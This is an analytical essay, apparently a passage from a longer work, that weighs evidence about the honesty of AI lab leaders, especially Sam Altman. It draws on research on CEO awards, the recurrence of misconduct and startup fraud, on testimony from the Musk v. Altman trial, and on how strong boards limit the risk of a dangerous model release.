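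A colleague's account of how candid a famous founder was in the early days may therefore be sincere and still be heavily influenced by what happened later. Emails, minutes and references written before anyone knew the outcome are much better evidence. Some praise of Altman does date from that early. In 2008, when Loopt was still struggling, Paul Graham wrote that one could drop Altman on an island of cannibals and come back five years later to find him king. Graham was strongly praising Altman's ability, but his remark leaves open how Altman would treat the people under his power.

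The effect also makes a founder whose company collapses seem to have been evasive all along, so critics' memories of Loopt deserve the same skepticism.

### What happened after chief executives won awards

Success may also change how leaders behave. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate tested this in *Superstar CEOs* (2009), using prizes that business magazines and other organisations gave to American chief executives between 1975 and 2002. They compared each winner with a chief executive who had looked about equally likely to win but hadn't, estimating those chances from things like company size and recent returns. Simply comparing winners before and after their prizes would mislead, because people win such prizes after unusually good years, and an ordinary year usually follows.

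Over the next three years, the winners' companies returned roughly 15% to 26% less to shareholders than the companies of similar non-winners. The winners' pay still rose, including relative to that of other executives at their companies. They also spent more time sitting on outside boards and writing books. Earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother, became more common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse* reports that it increased quickly with the number of awards a chief executive had won.

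Earnings management is often legal, so this is evidence of less commitment to candour rather than of fraud. Matching also can't remove every difference between award winners and other CEOs. Malmendier and Tate accept that a trait that is hard to measure, such as charisma, might attract awards and also lead to outside interests and erratic results. But the effects were strongest at firms with weak governance, which they measured by counting rules that protect managers from shareholders, and charisma alone would not obviously explain that pattern.

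Time magazine named Altman its CEO of the Year in 2023. On this evidence, the award does not justify relaxing the checks on him, and arguably it is grounds for reviewing them.

### One success and one lie

Psychologists have found that people give more weight to good evidence when they judge ability and to bad evidence when they judge honesty. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed an explanation in 1979. A strong chess player can play a terrible game when tired, but a beginner can't play a brilliant one, so one brilliant game is stronger evidence about a player's ability than several poor ones. Dishonest people tell the truth most of the time because it is usually convenient, but honest people seldom tell serious lies, so one serious lie is stronger evidence about a person's honesty than many truthful statements.

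In 1987, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston reported experiments in which people judged others from descriptions of what they had done. Bad acts influenced judgements of honesty more than good acts did, while the reverse was true for judgements of ability.

These experiments concern how people judge, and people might be judging badly. Some invented numbers suggest that they are being fairly sensible. Suppose that when the truth is awkward, an honest chief executive misleads the board 1 time in 100, and a dishonest one 10 times in 100. The calculation then goes as follows:

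- One candid report has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, in favour of honesty.
- One deception has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.01, or 10, in favour of dishonesty.
- Since 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is about 10, it takes about 24 candid reports to cancel one deception, if each occasion is independent.

Success is less reliable evidence of ability in business than in chess, because some founders and investors get rich by luck, while nobody plays a brilliant game of chess that way. How strongly a lie counts as evidence of dishonesty depends heavily on how serious it is. Almost everybody tells small social lies, so catching a leader in one should change our view of their honesty very little.

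### What earlier misconduct predicts

Financial advisers are a good group for testing whether past misconduct predicts more of it, because their disciplinary records are public. Egan and colleagues counted as misconduct customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, final rulings by regulators and courts, and departures from a firm after allegations. They left out complaints that were pending, withdrawn or rejected. About 7.3% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 0.6% offended in an average year.

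Among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, those with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to offend, which made them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. The difference lasted for years. Of advisers disciplined in a given year, 11% were disciplined again the next year, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth.

Much of this misconduct was not outright lying. About a quarter of the disputes concerned unsuitable investments, and only around 7% involved fraud. But past offences strongly predicted new ones even when Egan and colleagues looked only at clearer cases of dishonesty, such as forgery and unauthorised trading.

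The same study can be used to compare how well a past offence and past success predict misconduct. If 600 of 100,000 advisers will offend this year, the average rate is 0.6%. Past offenders offend at five times that rate, or 3%. Success can be measured by client money, if half of the advisers manage ten times as much as the other half. Egan and colleagues estimated that managing 10% more money went with a rise of 0.005 percentage points in the yearly chance of misconduct. Ten times as much money is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so the half managing more would offend at a rate of 0.66% and the other half at 0.54%, a difference of 0.12 points.

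| | All advisers | With a misconduct record | Managing ten times as much money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will offend this year | 600 | 218 | 330 |
| Will not | 99,400 | 7,062 | 49,670 |

Among advisers who will offend, 36% (218 of 600) have a past record, compared with 7.1% (7,062 of 99,400) of those who will not, a likelihood ratio of about 5. For managing ten times as much money, the shares are 55% and 50%, a ratio of 1.1. Success is certainly no sign of honesty here. It is weak evidence that an adviser will offend, though perhaps only because an adviser with more clients has more people who might complain.

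The ratio of 5 may be somewhat high. When the researchers also controlled for the quality and productivity of advisers still active in the industry, a past record added 1.4 points instead of 2.4. That would reduce the ratio to a little over 3, which still makes a past record far more informative than success.

Misconduct by advisers was also about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct. These leaders may tolerate misconduct, or firms that already tolerate it may choose them.

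Research on investment managers supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, Dimmock and Gerken (2012) tried to predict fraud from forms that firms must file with the SEC. Past legal and regulatory violations, conflicts of interest and disclosures about monitoring all helped predict it. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of the frauds and over 40% of the money lost. Because fraud is rare, that group would also have included about 5% of honest firms, so a fraudulent firm was roughly six times as likely as an honest one to be in it. The riskier firms did not compensate investors with better performance or lower fees. Dimmock and Gerken suggest in an earlier version, *Finding Bernie Madoff*, that investors weren't making full use of this public information.

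In a follow-up, Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than firm-wide fraud. Deception by a chief executive is probably closer to firm-wide fraud, so a ratio of 6 may be too high for judging leaders.

An offence outside business can still be informative about an executive's honesty at work. In *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud at work. Owning luxury goods did not predict that an executive would personally commit fraud, but chief executives with expensive tastes ran companies with looser controls. The study also examined unintentional reporting errors, which loose controls can let through. These findings suggest that luxury purchases are poor evidence of an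 executive's dishonesty but have some relevance to governance.

### Fraud in venture-backed startups

The research on advisers and executives does not show whether startups are different. Dyck and colleagues collected 614 cases (654 in their revised summary) in which a lawsuit, an official action or a credible news report alleged fraud at a venture-backed American company founded since 2000. Of the companies that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% were involved in a detected case. The share committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021.

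To find out what predicted these frauds, the researchers followed about 79,000 startups year by year until a fraud began or the company closed, was sold or listed. They allowed for industry, size, valuation and other things that make detection more likely. Several of their results bear on whether success is a good sign:

- **Experience.** Each additional 10 percentage points of founders who had started a company before went with a fraud rate about 3% higher. The effect is weak, and "before" includes failures.
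- **Valuation.** A startup valued 10% higher had a fraud rate 28% higher. Investors' high expectations may put pressure on founders, but valuable companies also attract more lawsuits.
- **Hot markets.** Startups that first raised money when prices in their industry were high were more likely to commit fraud later. Gompers and colleagues found that good timing also helps founders succeed, so the same boom may produce both.

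A stock-market listing, which Gompers and colleagues use as their measure of success, does not show that a company is honest either. From 2002 to 2023, 8.6% of newly listed companies with venture backing faced a shareholder class action about the period soon after the listing, compared with 3.4% of those without venture backing. These figures exclude cases that courts dismissed, but many of the rest ended in settlements, which rarely include an admission of wrongdoing.

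ECGI's *Venture capital has a fraud problem* concludes: "The problem is not mainly who founders are." Together, the governance measures had 5.6 times the explanatory power of the founders' characteristics. Startups with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control.

That conclusion goes further than their data allow. They measured founders' age, sex, education, earlier experience as a founder and whether they founded the company alone. None of these measures honesty, and they didn't include earlier misconduct, which was so informative about advisers. The study gives good reason to stop inferring character from a founder's CV, but it can't show that character is unimportant. It also doesn't prove that founder control causes fraud, since founders who plan to mislead investors may also bargain harder for control. However, the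 pattern held within the same company over time, which makes that explanation less likely.

### From a group to one person

A person with a record can still be very likely to behave well, even if the likelihood ratio is 5. Of the 7,280 imaginary advisers with a record, 7,062, or 97%, commit no detected offence this year, so anyone who treated them all as cheats would be wrong about most of them, at least over one year. A record is a good reason to check someone's statements and limit the damage they could do, but not to assume that their next statement is false.

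A clean record is only mildly reassuring, because 382 of the 600 new offenders had one. Its likelihood ratio of about 0.7 lowers the odds of an offence by roughly a third. It should probably count for less with lab leaders, because advisers have to report complaints and rulings to a public register, while outsiders learn about a lab leader's past mainly from court files, journalists and former colleagues, some of whom may have signed agreements not to talk.

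All of these studies also depend on misconduct being detected. If regulators watch past offenders more closely, they will catch more of their new offences, and the ratio will look too high. If successful people are better at hiding misconduct or can afford to settle quietly, they will look more honest than they are. Egan and colleagues checked complaints from customers separately from those made by firms and regulators, and found the same pattern, with more misconduct at firms whose clients are ordinary savers. That supports one of their findings, but nobody can run a similar check on the heads of AI labs.

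The kind of accusation matters as well. Egan and colleagues note that more than half of American doctors face a malpractice claim during their careers, so a single claim hardly distinguishes a bad doctor from a good one. Lawsuits in venture capital may be similar. Epstein's *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* describes research in which about a quarter of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. A famous company worth hundreds of billions of dollars attracts lawsuits from rivals, investors and former partners whatever its leader is like. The number of suits against a lab leader is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the documents and sworn testimony they produce are usually more informative.

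The offences in these studies also differ greatly from the conduct that matters at a lab. Selling a pensioner an unsuitable annuity is unlike giving directors an incomplete account of a safety test, and the ratio for one may not apply to the other. An earlier episode is most informative when it closely resembles the decision at issue, for example when the person had to give unwelcome information to people who could say no. Even then, the ratio of 5 is too high for an untested allegation, because it comes from cases that had mostly ended in a settlement or a ruling.

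## Examining conduct in earlier posts

There is no public register of complaints about lab leaders, so evidence about a leader's integrity has to come from the ordinary events of a career. How the leader left each post is a good place to start, because a departure often brings out complaints that colleagues had kept to themselves. It also helps to know whether those colleagues had a stake in what they said, whether the leader disclosed conflicts of interest early enough for someone to act on them, and whether the leader's public statements match the documents.

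The table ranks the usual sources from strongest to weakest.

| Source | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the time, such as emails and minutes | The writer didn't know how things would turn out | The writer may have been wrong, and lawyers choose which documents to show |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and the other side can ask questions | Memories fade, and an opinion about someone's honesty is hard to prove false |
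| Named accounts | Readers can check the person's role and interests | Nobody punishes a speaker for leaving things out |
| Anonymous accounts | People with something to lose can speak | Readers can't check the source's interests, and several sources may be repeating one story |
| Advocacy, such as lawyers' speeches and press releases | It may point to real documents | An advocate leaves out whatever helps the other side |

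The order is only a starting point, because an anonymous source who was present at an event may know more about it than a sworn witness who heard about it later.

### Complaints at Loopt

The earliest reported complaints about Altman's honesty come from his first company, Loopt. Gizmodo, citing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that senior employees asked Loopt's board to fire him because of concerns about his transparency. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2023 that a group of them did so twice, complaining of deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The board kept him until Green Dot bought the company.

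This is fairly weak evidence. The employees are anonymous, no letter or board minutes are public, and the two publications may have spoken to the same people. The directors presumably heard the complaints in more detail than the public has and still kept Altman, though they may have had nobody else to run a struggling startup.

Mark Jacobstein, a former Loopt executive, told the Journal, under his own name, that when Altman imagines something to be true, it more or less becomes true in his head. Jacobstein thought this a valuable trait in an ambitious founder. His remark is useful because he is friendly to Altman. It suggests that Altman overstates things he believes, which is better than planned deceit but would still be a problem in someone describing a safety test.

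WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports a more specific allegation about Loopt. In May 2026, a lawyer for Elon Musk alleged in court that Altman had lied about how many people used Loopt each day. The lawyer's question doesn't prove this, but someone with Loopt's old records could check it by comparing the figures the company gave investors with its server logs. Green Dot had little reason to check, because it planned to close the app.

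### Leaving Y Combinator

When Altman stepped down as president of Y Combinator in March 2019, the public explanation was that he wanted to concentrate on OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that, since Business Insider notes that he left three days before OpenAI announced its new for-profit arm. But in November 2023, the Washington Post reported that Paul Graham had fired him. According to Futurism's summary of the Post's report, three unnamed people said Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to do it.

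The Wall Street Journal then published a milder version, reporting that longtime partners resented the time Altman spent at OpenAI and were losing faith in him as a leader, and that the firm's leaders asked him to resign. Graham told the Journal that if anyone had "fired" Altman, it was Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and a fellow founder of the firm, but that the word was wrong because Altman had agreed immediately. In 2024 Graham said they had told Altman to choose between the two jobs, and would have been "fine with that too" if he had found someone else to run OpenAI. Altman also denies that Y Combinator fired him.

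The later accounts agree that Y Combinator's leaders told Altman he could not carry on as he was, and that he then left. They disagree about whether his divided attention was the only reason. Gizmodo's summary of the New Yorker investigation says that accusations of dishonesty had followed him from Loopt to Y Combinator. Graham's willingness to let him stay is evidence that dishonesty was not the reason, since few people would want to keep a president they considered a liar. But Graham described that willingness five years later, and other partners may have trusted Altman less than he did.

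Graham also has money at stake. Gruber (2026), citing one unnamed source, reports that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Graham and Livingston presumably own only part of that. Gruber also points out that Graham has denied firing Altman but has not called him honest. This omission is weak evidence because Graham was responding to a question about the firing, though he has had plenty of other chances to call Altman honest. In the 2014 announcement *Sam Altman for President*, Graham praised Altman's intelligence and understanding of startups.

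Even in a smaller matter, Altman's motive is hard to establish. In 2019 a post on Y Combinator's website said that he was becoming its chairman, but he never did. According to the Journal, he had announced the move before the partners agreed to it, and the firm later deleted the announcement. Emails from that spring might show whether he misunderstood the partners or hoped to pressure them into agreeing, but none are public.

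One of the Post's sources separately complained that Altman had used a fund he ran with his brother Jack to invest personally in startups he found through Y Combinator. Others at the firm had done similar things, and the firm later restricted the practice.

### Investments that overlap with OpenAI's business

The same question has come up at OpenAI on a much larger scale. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a document that Musk's lawyers showed in court, listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The table gives the best-documented cases. The Helion figures and the value of the Reddit deal come from GeekWire, which followed the hearing by audio.

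| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI | Altman's account of his role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, nuclear fusion | About $1.65 billion, roughly a third of the company | A 2024 agreement on possible future power, and another in March 2026 | He suggested working with Helion, then stood aside from the decision and final terms |
| Stripe, payments | $633 million | A business deal | He generally stands aside |
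| Retro Biosciences, longevity | $258 million | A business deal | He generally stands aside |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $3.2 million | A $10 billion computing deal | He generally stands aside |
| Reddit | None; it was worth over $600 million at the 2024 listing | A $200 million data deal in 2024 | He took part in the talks, and the board approved the final terms |

The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest it creates. If the Cerebras contract doubled the chip company's value, Altman would gain $3.2 million, a trivial amount for him. But a 10% rise in Helion's value would make him about $165 million richer. Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on what investors expect, and an agreement with OpenAI, the world's best-known AI company, could easily raise their expectations.

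Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides", meaning that he took no part for either OpenAI or Helion. He said the recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. However, in late 2022, while still chairing Helion's board, he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. He was also spending "a huge percentage" of his working hours at OpenAI on finding energy and computing power. A chief executive who recommends a company he chairs to his board has already influenced the decision, even if he doesn't vote on it.

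Altman probably did not hide his stake in Helion. His $375 million investment was public in 2021, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. According to The Standard, Taylor said Altman had sent a note detailing them before the board updated its conflicts policy. But Taylor joined the board in late 2023, so he can't speak from experience about what Altman told the directors in 2022.

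Altman said the talks with Reddit grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. He said other people were in the room and called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal". That description is generous, since recusal normally means staying out of the negotiation. If the directors knew about his stake and asked him anyway, they bear much of the responsibility.

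There is more reason to doubt that Altman properly disclosed his ownership of a venture fund. Rude Vulture, a minor website, quotes trial testimony that directors learned he owned the fund only after one of them, Adam D'Angelo, began asking questions. The fund appears to be the OpenAI Startup Fund, which backs young AI companies. OpenAI said in 2024 that the arrangement had been temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund, and it transferred control to someone else. Even if he had no financial interest, the directors needed to know that he owned it.

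The House Oversight Committee asked Altman in May 2026 for documents on conflicts of interest, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to look closely at OpenAI. The requests show that officials consider the questions serious, but neither is a finding of wrongdoing.

### What Altman told the Senate

In May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman at a hearing whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Three years later, he confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a rewritten TechCrunch report, states that he explained he was only a passive investor in a Y Combinator fund, and that people understand what this means. Musk's lawyer asked whether Altman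 had thought Kennedy was a sophisticated investor.

Nobody has published the size of the interest. Suppose Altman was entitled to 1% of Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI, and that the stake was 0.6% of the company in 2023, the same share Gruber's source reports now. Investors valued OpenAI at about $28 billion that spring, so his interest would have been worth around $1.7 million. At a valuation of $852 billion, it would be worth $51 million. If he was entitled to 10%, both figures would be ten times higher.

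Altman's answer was true if "equity" means shares he owned directly. But Kennedy had asked about money, and a listener would reasonably have concluded that Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI's success. Adding the word "direct" would have avoided this. However, OpenAI's website has described the interest, and a witness quoted by Rude Vulture said the description had been there "for as long as I can remember". Altman would be unlikely to leave it there if he were trying to conceal the stake. His answer was misleading by omission, apparently on a small scale, and is modest evidence that his statements need careful reading.

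### Musk v. Altman

Much of this evidence became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He claimed that this money had created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use money for a particular public purpose. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust and enriched themselves by building a for-profit business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for Altman's removal and about $150 billion, which would go to charity.

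The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final say, and she adopted its verdict (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits.

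The time limit for suing was three years. Musk filed in August 2024, so his case was on time only if he did not know, and had no good reason to know, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 were acceptable because they capped its returns, and that Musk discovered the real breach only when he learned the terms of a third deal in late 2022. Microsoft's lawyer pointed to a September 2020 tweet in which Musk said Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* describes both arguments.

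The verdict therefore gives almost no information about Altman's honesty, because a defendant, honest or not, wins if the plaintiff sued too late. Musk's response also went well beyond the verdict, since the jury didn't decide whether the two men had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. He said there was "no question" that they had, and that only the date was in doubt, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

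### What former colleagues said under oath

The testimony is much more informative than the verdict. The table lists what the main witnesses said about Altman's honesty and what might have influenced them.

| Witness | Testimony about Altman | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and former chief scientist | Confirmed writing in 2023 of a "consistent pattern of lying" | Now runs a rival lab, but had kept a financial interest in OpenAI |
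| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | Said he was "not always" honest and had undermined her | Now runs a rival lab |
| Helen Toner, former director | Described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight | Voted to dismiss him in November 2023 and later lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley, former director | Said he had misled the board | The same as Toner |
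| Elon Musk, co-founder | Called him a liar | Brought the lawsuit and founded a rival lab |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist | Said Altman had been honest in their direct dealings | Works for OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman | Called him forthright | Chairs the board that keeps him in his job |

Altman rejected his critics' descriptions and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Reports of his exact answers differ. WIRED reported that he said it was up to the jurors whether to believe him, while Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reported that he said they should believe him. Bloomberg wrote that Murati had described Musk "creating chaos" among executives, but her own 2022 memo used the word "chaos" about Altman's leadership, so Bloomberg probably named the wrong man. The official transcript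 is a better source for quoting a witness against a leader.

Counts of the hostile witnesses also differ. The Standard says that Molo cited eight people in cross-examination, while a column in Advisor Perspectives says that five took the stand. The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists four of the five, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, as former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived. Musk is the fifth. (Jurors saw Toner and Murati on video, so "took the stand" isn't quite accurate for them.) The larger count seems to include people whose criticism Molo quoted without calling them to testify. WIRED mentions two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who founded Anthropic with him. That makes seven, and the coverage doesn't make clear who the eighth was.

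The five critics' accounts are also not all independent. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had included some secondhand claims without checking them with the people concerned. One of these was that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Toner said that Sutskever's concerns were a starting point for the board's decision. So Murati's experiences probably influenced the memo, and the memo influenced the directors. Toner and McCauley also dealt with Altman themselves, so their accounts add some independent evidence. Counting the four former colleagues as two independent accounts seems about right.

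Rivalry can't explain all of this. Sutskever wrote his memo while he was still at OpenAI, before he had his own lab, and his financial interest in the company gave him a reason to protect its reputation. He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return, but he did so to try to save the company from destruction, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He changed his mind about the dismissal, but he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the accusation.

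Murati wrote her memo even earlier, in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out and long before the board turned against Altman. She wrote it for him alone, so she had no audience to impress. But she was criticizing his management, writing that constant panic about projects and people caused "chaos and churn", so the memo adds little to the evidence on his honesty.

The defence witnesses' accounts are easy to reconcile with the critics'. Achiam's experience can be real without contradicting Murati's. Taylor has supervised Altman since late 2023, and Altman had good reason to be careful with a new board. Candour towards that board would be good news, even if it began only after his dismissal.

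Most of the reported testimony consists of general judgements, which outsiders can't check, so a specific incident is much more useful. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told Murati, citing OpenAI's lawyers, that a new model did not need to go through the company's safety review board. Murati asked the top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. It may have been an honest misunderstanding, and messages between Altman and the lawyer might show whether it was. If Altman invented the advice, this episode matters more than his record at Loopt, because the public relies on a lab's leader for this kind of statement.

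OpenAI's lawyers called Molo's approach "character assassination", and Tech Brew reports that they filed a brief complaining of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The complaint was fair about some of his questions. The judge stopped him from bringing up the New Yorker profile and reminded the jury that lawyers' questions are not evidence. But the complaint doesn't apply to sworn answers from people who had worked with Altman for years.

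### The evidence about Musk

Musk told the court that his donations came with conditions. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions, and none did. Those witnesses included Musk's financial adviser Jared Birchall, his former chief of staff Sam Teller and his adviser Shivon Zilis. People who have worked for Musk have reason to support his account, so it is strong evidence against it that they did not. OpenAI's lawyers also showed the jury documents in which Musk did not object to raising as much as $10 billion.

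Musk presented himself as a defender of the nonprofit against anyone who would control AI for private gain. But in 2017 he wanted a majority of the shares in a for-profit OpenAI, and he later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Altman testified that Musk promised to give up control in time but would not put the promise in a contract, and that Musk suggested control might pass to his children if he died. Altman has a personal interest in this account, but Sutskever, who had no reason to help him, said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me".

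An email from Sutskever and Brockman that September is better evidence than Musk's or Altman's memory, because they knew both men as colleagues and wrote it before anyone had sued. They worried that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over the technology. In the same negotiation, they told Altman that they hadn't been able to trust his judgements. Altman had been thinking of running for governor of California, and they asked him whether AI was truly his main motivation or whether it served his political goals.

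The venture investor Vinod Khosla is a weaker witness because he has put money into OpenAI and, by his own account, was not privy to its internal battles. He told Fortune (2026) that Musk seemed to want OpenAI as a "private fiefdom", but said listeners should "take that with a grain of salt".

Musk's $38 million was about 4% of the $1 billion that Bloomberg says he initially pledged. According to Altman, Musk stopped his quarterly donations after failing to get control. A donor may reasonably stop giving to a project whose direction he dislikes, but the gap between the pledge and the payments is large and matters when judging whether Musk keeps his word. He also had a commercial reason to sue, because removing Altman and undoing OpenAI's structure would have helped his own lab, xAI. His offer to give any damages to charity removes the damages as a motive, but not the benefit to xAI. xAI's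 separate suit, which accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, also failed, though losing a lawsuit is not evidence of dishonesty. A judge dismissed it in June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to take the secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The most serious evidence about Musk's honesty comes from other cases. Investors in Twitter accused him of trying to manipulate its share price before he bought the company, and a jury found against him in 2026. A judge mostly upheld the verdict and Musk has appealed, according to Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026). In 2018 the SEC accused him of misleading investors by tweeting that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. He settled without admitting the allegation, paid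 $20 million and stepped down as chairman of Tesla's board. In 2023 a jury cleared him in an investor lawsuit over the same tweet.

A jury has ruled against Musk in a case about misleading investors, which no court has done with Altman. However, more of Altman's former close colleagues than Musk's have questioned his honesty under oath. A verdict after a full trial is stronger evidence, but the colleagues' testimony is more relevant to a lab's governance because several of them described what Altman told the people who were supposed to oversee him.

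### Amodei, Suleyman and Yang

The colleagues who left OpenAI with Dario Amodei to found Anthropic had watched him work for years and staked their careers on him, which is good evidence that they trusted him, although they also received shares in a company that became enormously valuable. Amodei is also a critic of Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the magazine drew on memos by Amodei and Sutskever, among other material, for its account of alleged deceptions. Because Amodei now competes with Altman, anything he wrote about him while still at OpenAI deserves considerably more weight than what he says about him today.

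Official announcements can reveal little about a leader's conduct, as Mustafa Suleyman's case shows. In August 2019 DeepMind said that Suleyman, its co-founder, was taking time out after ten hectic years, and he later moved to a job at Google. In January 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had accused him of bullying, and that DeepMind had hired an outside law firm to investigate and removed most of his management duties. DeepMind and Google confirmed that his management style had fallen short of their standards. Suleyman accepted that he had driven people too hard, and apologised.

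There is little doubt about what happened, given an independent investigation, his employer's confirmation and his own admission. The episode is evidence against his goodwill towards people who worked under him, but only weak evidence of whether he tells the truth. Most of Inflection's staff later followed him to Microsoft, which suggests either that he had changed or that they had never had the same trouble with him.

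Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, faced a complaint from investors in his earlier startup, Recurrent AI. In November 2024, several of them began arbitration in Hong Kong, claiming that he and a co-founder had started Moonshot and raised money for it before getting the necessary consent from Recurrent's investors. A lawyer for the founders said the claim had no basis in law or fact, and the investors reportedly withdrew it soon afterwards.

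The investors stood to gain from the claim, since Moonshot was already worth about $3 billion and a settlement might have brought them shares. They may also have been right. If Yang did go ahead without their consent, he ignored people who were entitled to refuse, which would be a bad sign in the head of a lab. Dated consent forms would probably show whether he had it, but arbitration is private and neither side has published any. The withdrawal is weak evidence either way, because investors might drop a weak claim or accept a good offer.

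## Finding out who can overrule or remove the leader

Recurrent AI's investors claimed that Yang needed their consent before starting another company. When other people hold such a right and can use it, a leader's faults do less damage, and outsiders have less need to judge the leader's character.

Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose a careless leader has a 20% chance of wanting to release a dangerous model and a careful leader has a 5% chance. The table gives the chance that the release goes ahead.

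| | Board stops 1 attempt in 10 | Board stops 9 attempts in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless leader | 18% | 2% |
| Careful leader | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Replacing the careless leader removes 13.5 percentage points of risk under the weak board but only 1.5 under the strong one. A careless leader with a strong board is also safer than a careful leader with a weak one. (This is a little too kind to strong boards, since a careless leader may also set about weakening the board.)

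### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) is the best-known test of this idea in business. It starts from a theory by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz about people who make honest mistakes. If a chief executive judges 80% of projects correctly and decides alone, the company approves 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones. If an equally accurate colleague must independently agree, the company approves 64% of the good projects and only 4% of the bad ones. The colleague's veto prevents most of the failures but also some of the successes, so a company whose leader decides alone should have more of both.

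Adams and colleagues looked for this pattern in 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They used three signs of a chief executive's power:

- The chief executive had founded the company (9% of the yearly observations).
- No other executive sat on the board (29%).
- The chief executive also chaired the board, and nobody else was president or chief operating officer (41%, by a slightly looser definition).

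They estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the market and calculated the part of each month's return that the market did not explain. They then compared the size of that part, whether gain or loss, across companies, allowing for industry, age, size, debt and the chief executive's shareholding.

The unexplained part averaged 6.5 percentage points a month. It was 18.5% larger when a founder was in charge and 4.6% larger when the chief executive was the only executive on the board, while holding several titles made no reliable difference. In a separate test of how much each company's returns varied over the whole period, the founder effect was about 22%. When the researchers combined the three signs of power, the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers.

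Riskier companies might be more likely to have powerful leaders. Adams and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the results were consistent with power causing the variation. The companies they studied were established corporations in the 1990s, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to AI labs, although the mechanism could well be the same.

In the same data, companies run by their founders were more profitable and more highly valued on average, so this is not an argument against founders as such. Tuck School of Business' *The Case for Powerful CEOs* describes research by Professor Phillips suggesting that powerful chief executives are more likely to do well where products change quickly, as they do in AI. An investor who owns shares in fifty companies may accept a few disastrous failures in exchange for a few big successes. The public can't spread the risk of a dangerous model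 this way, because a good result at another lab would not undo the harm.

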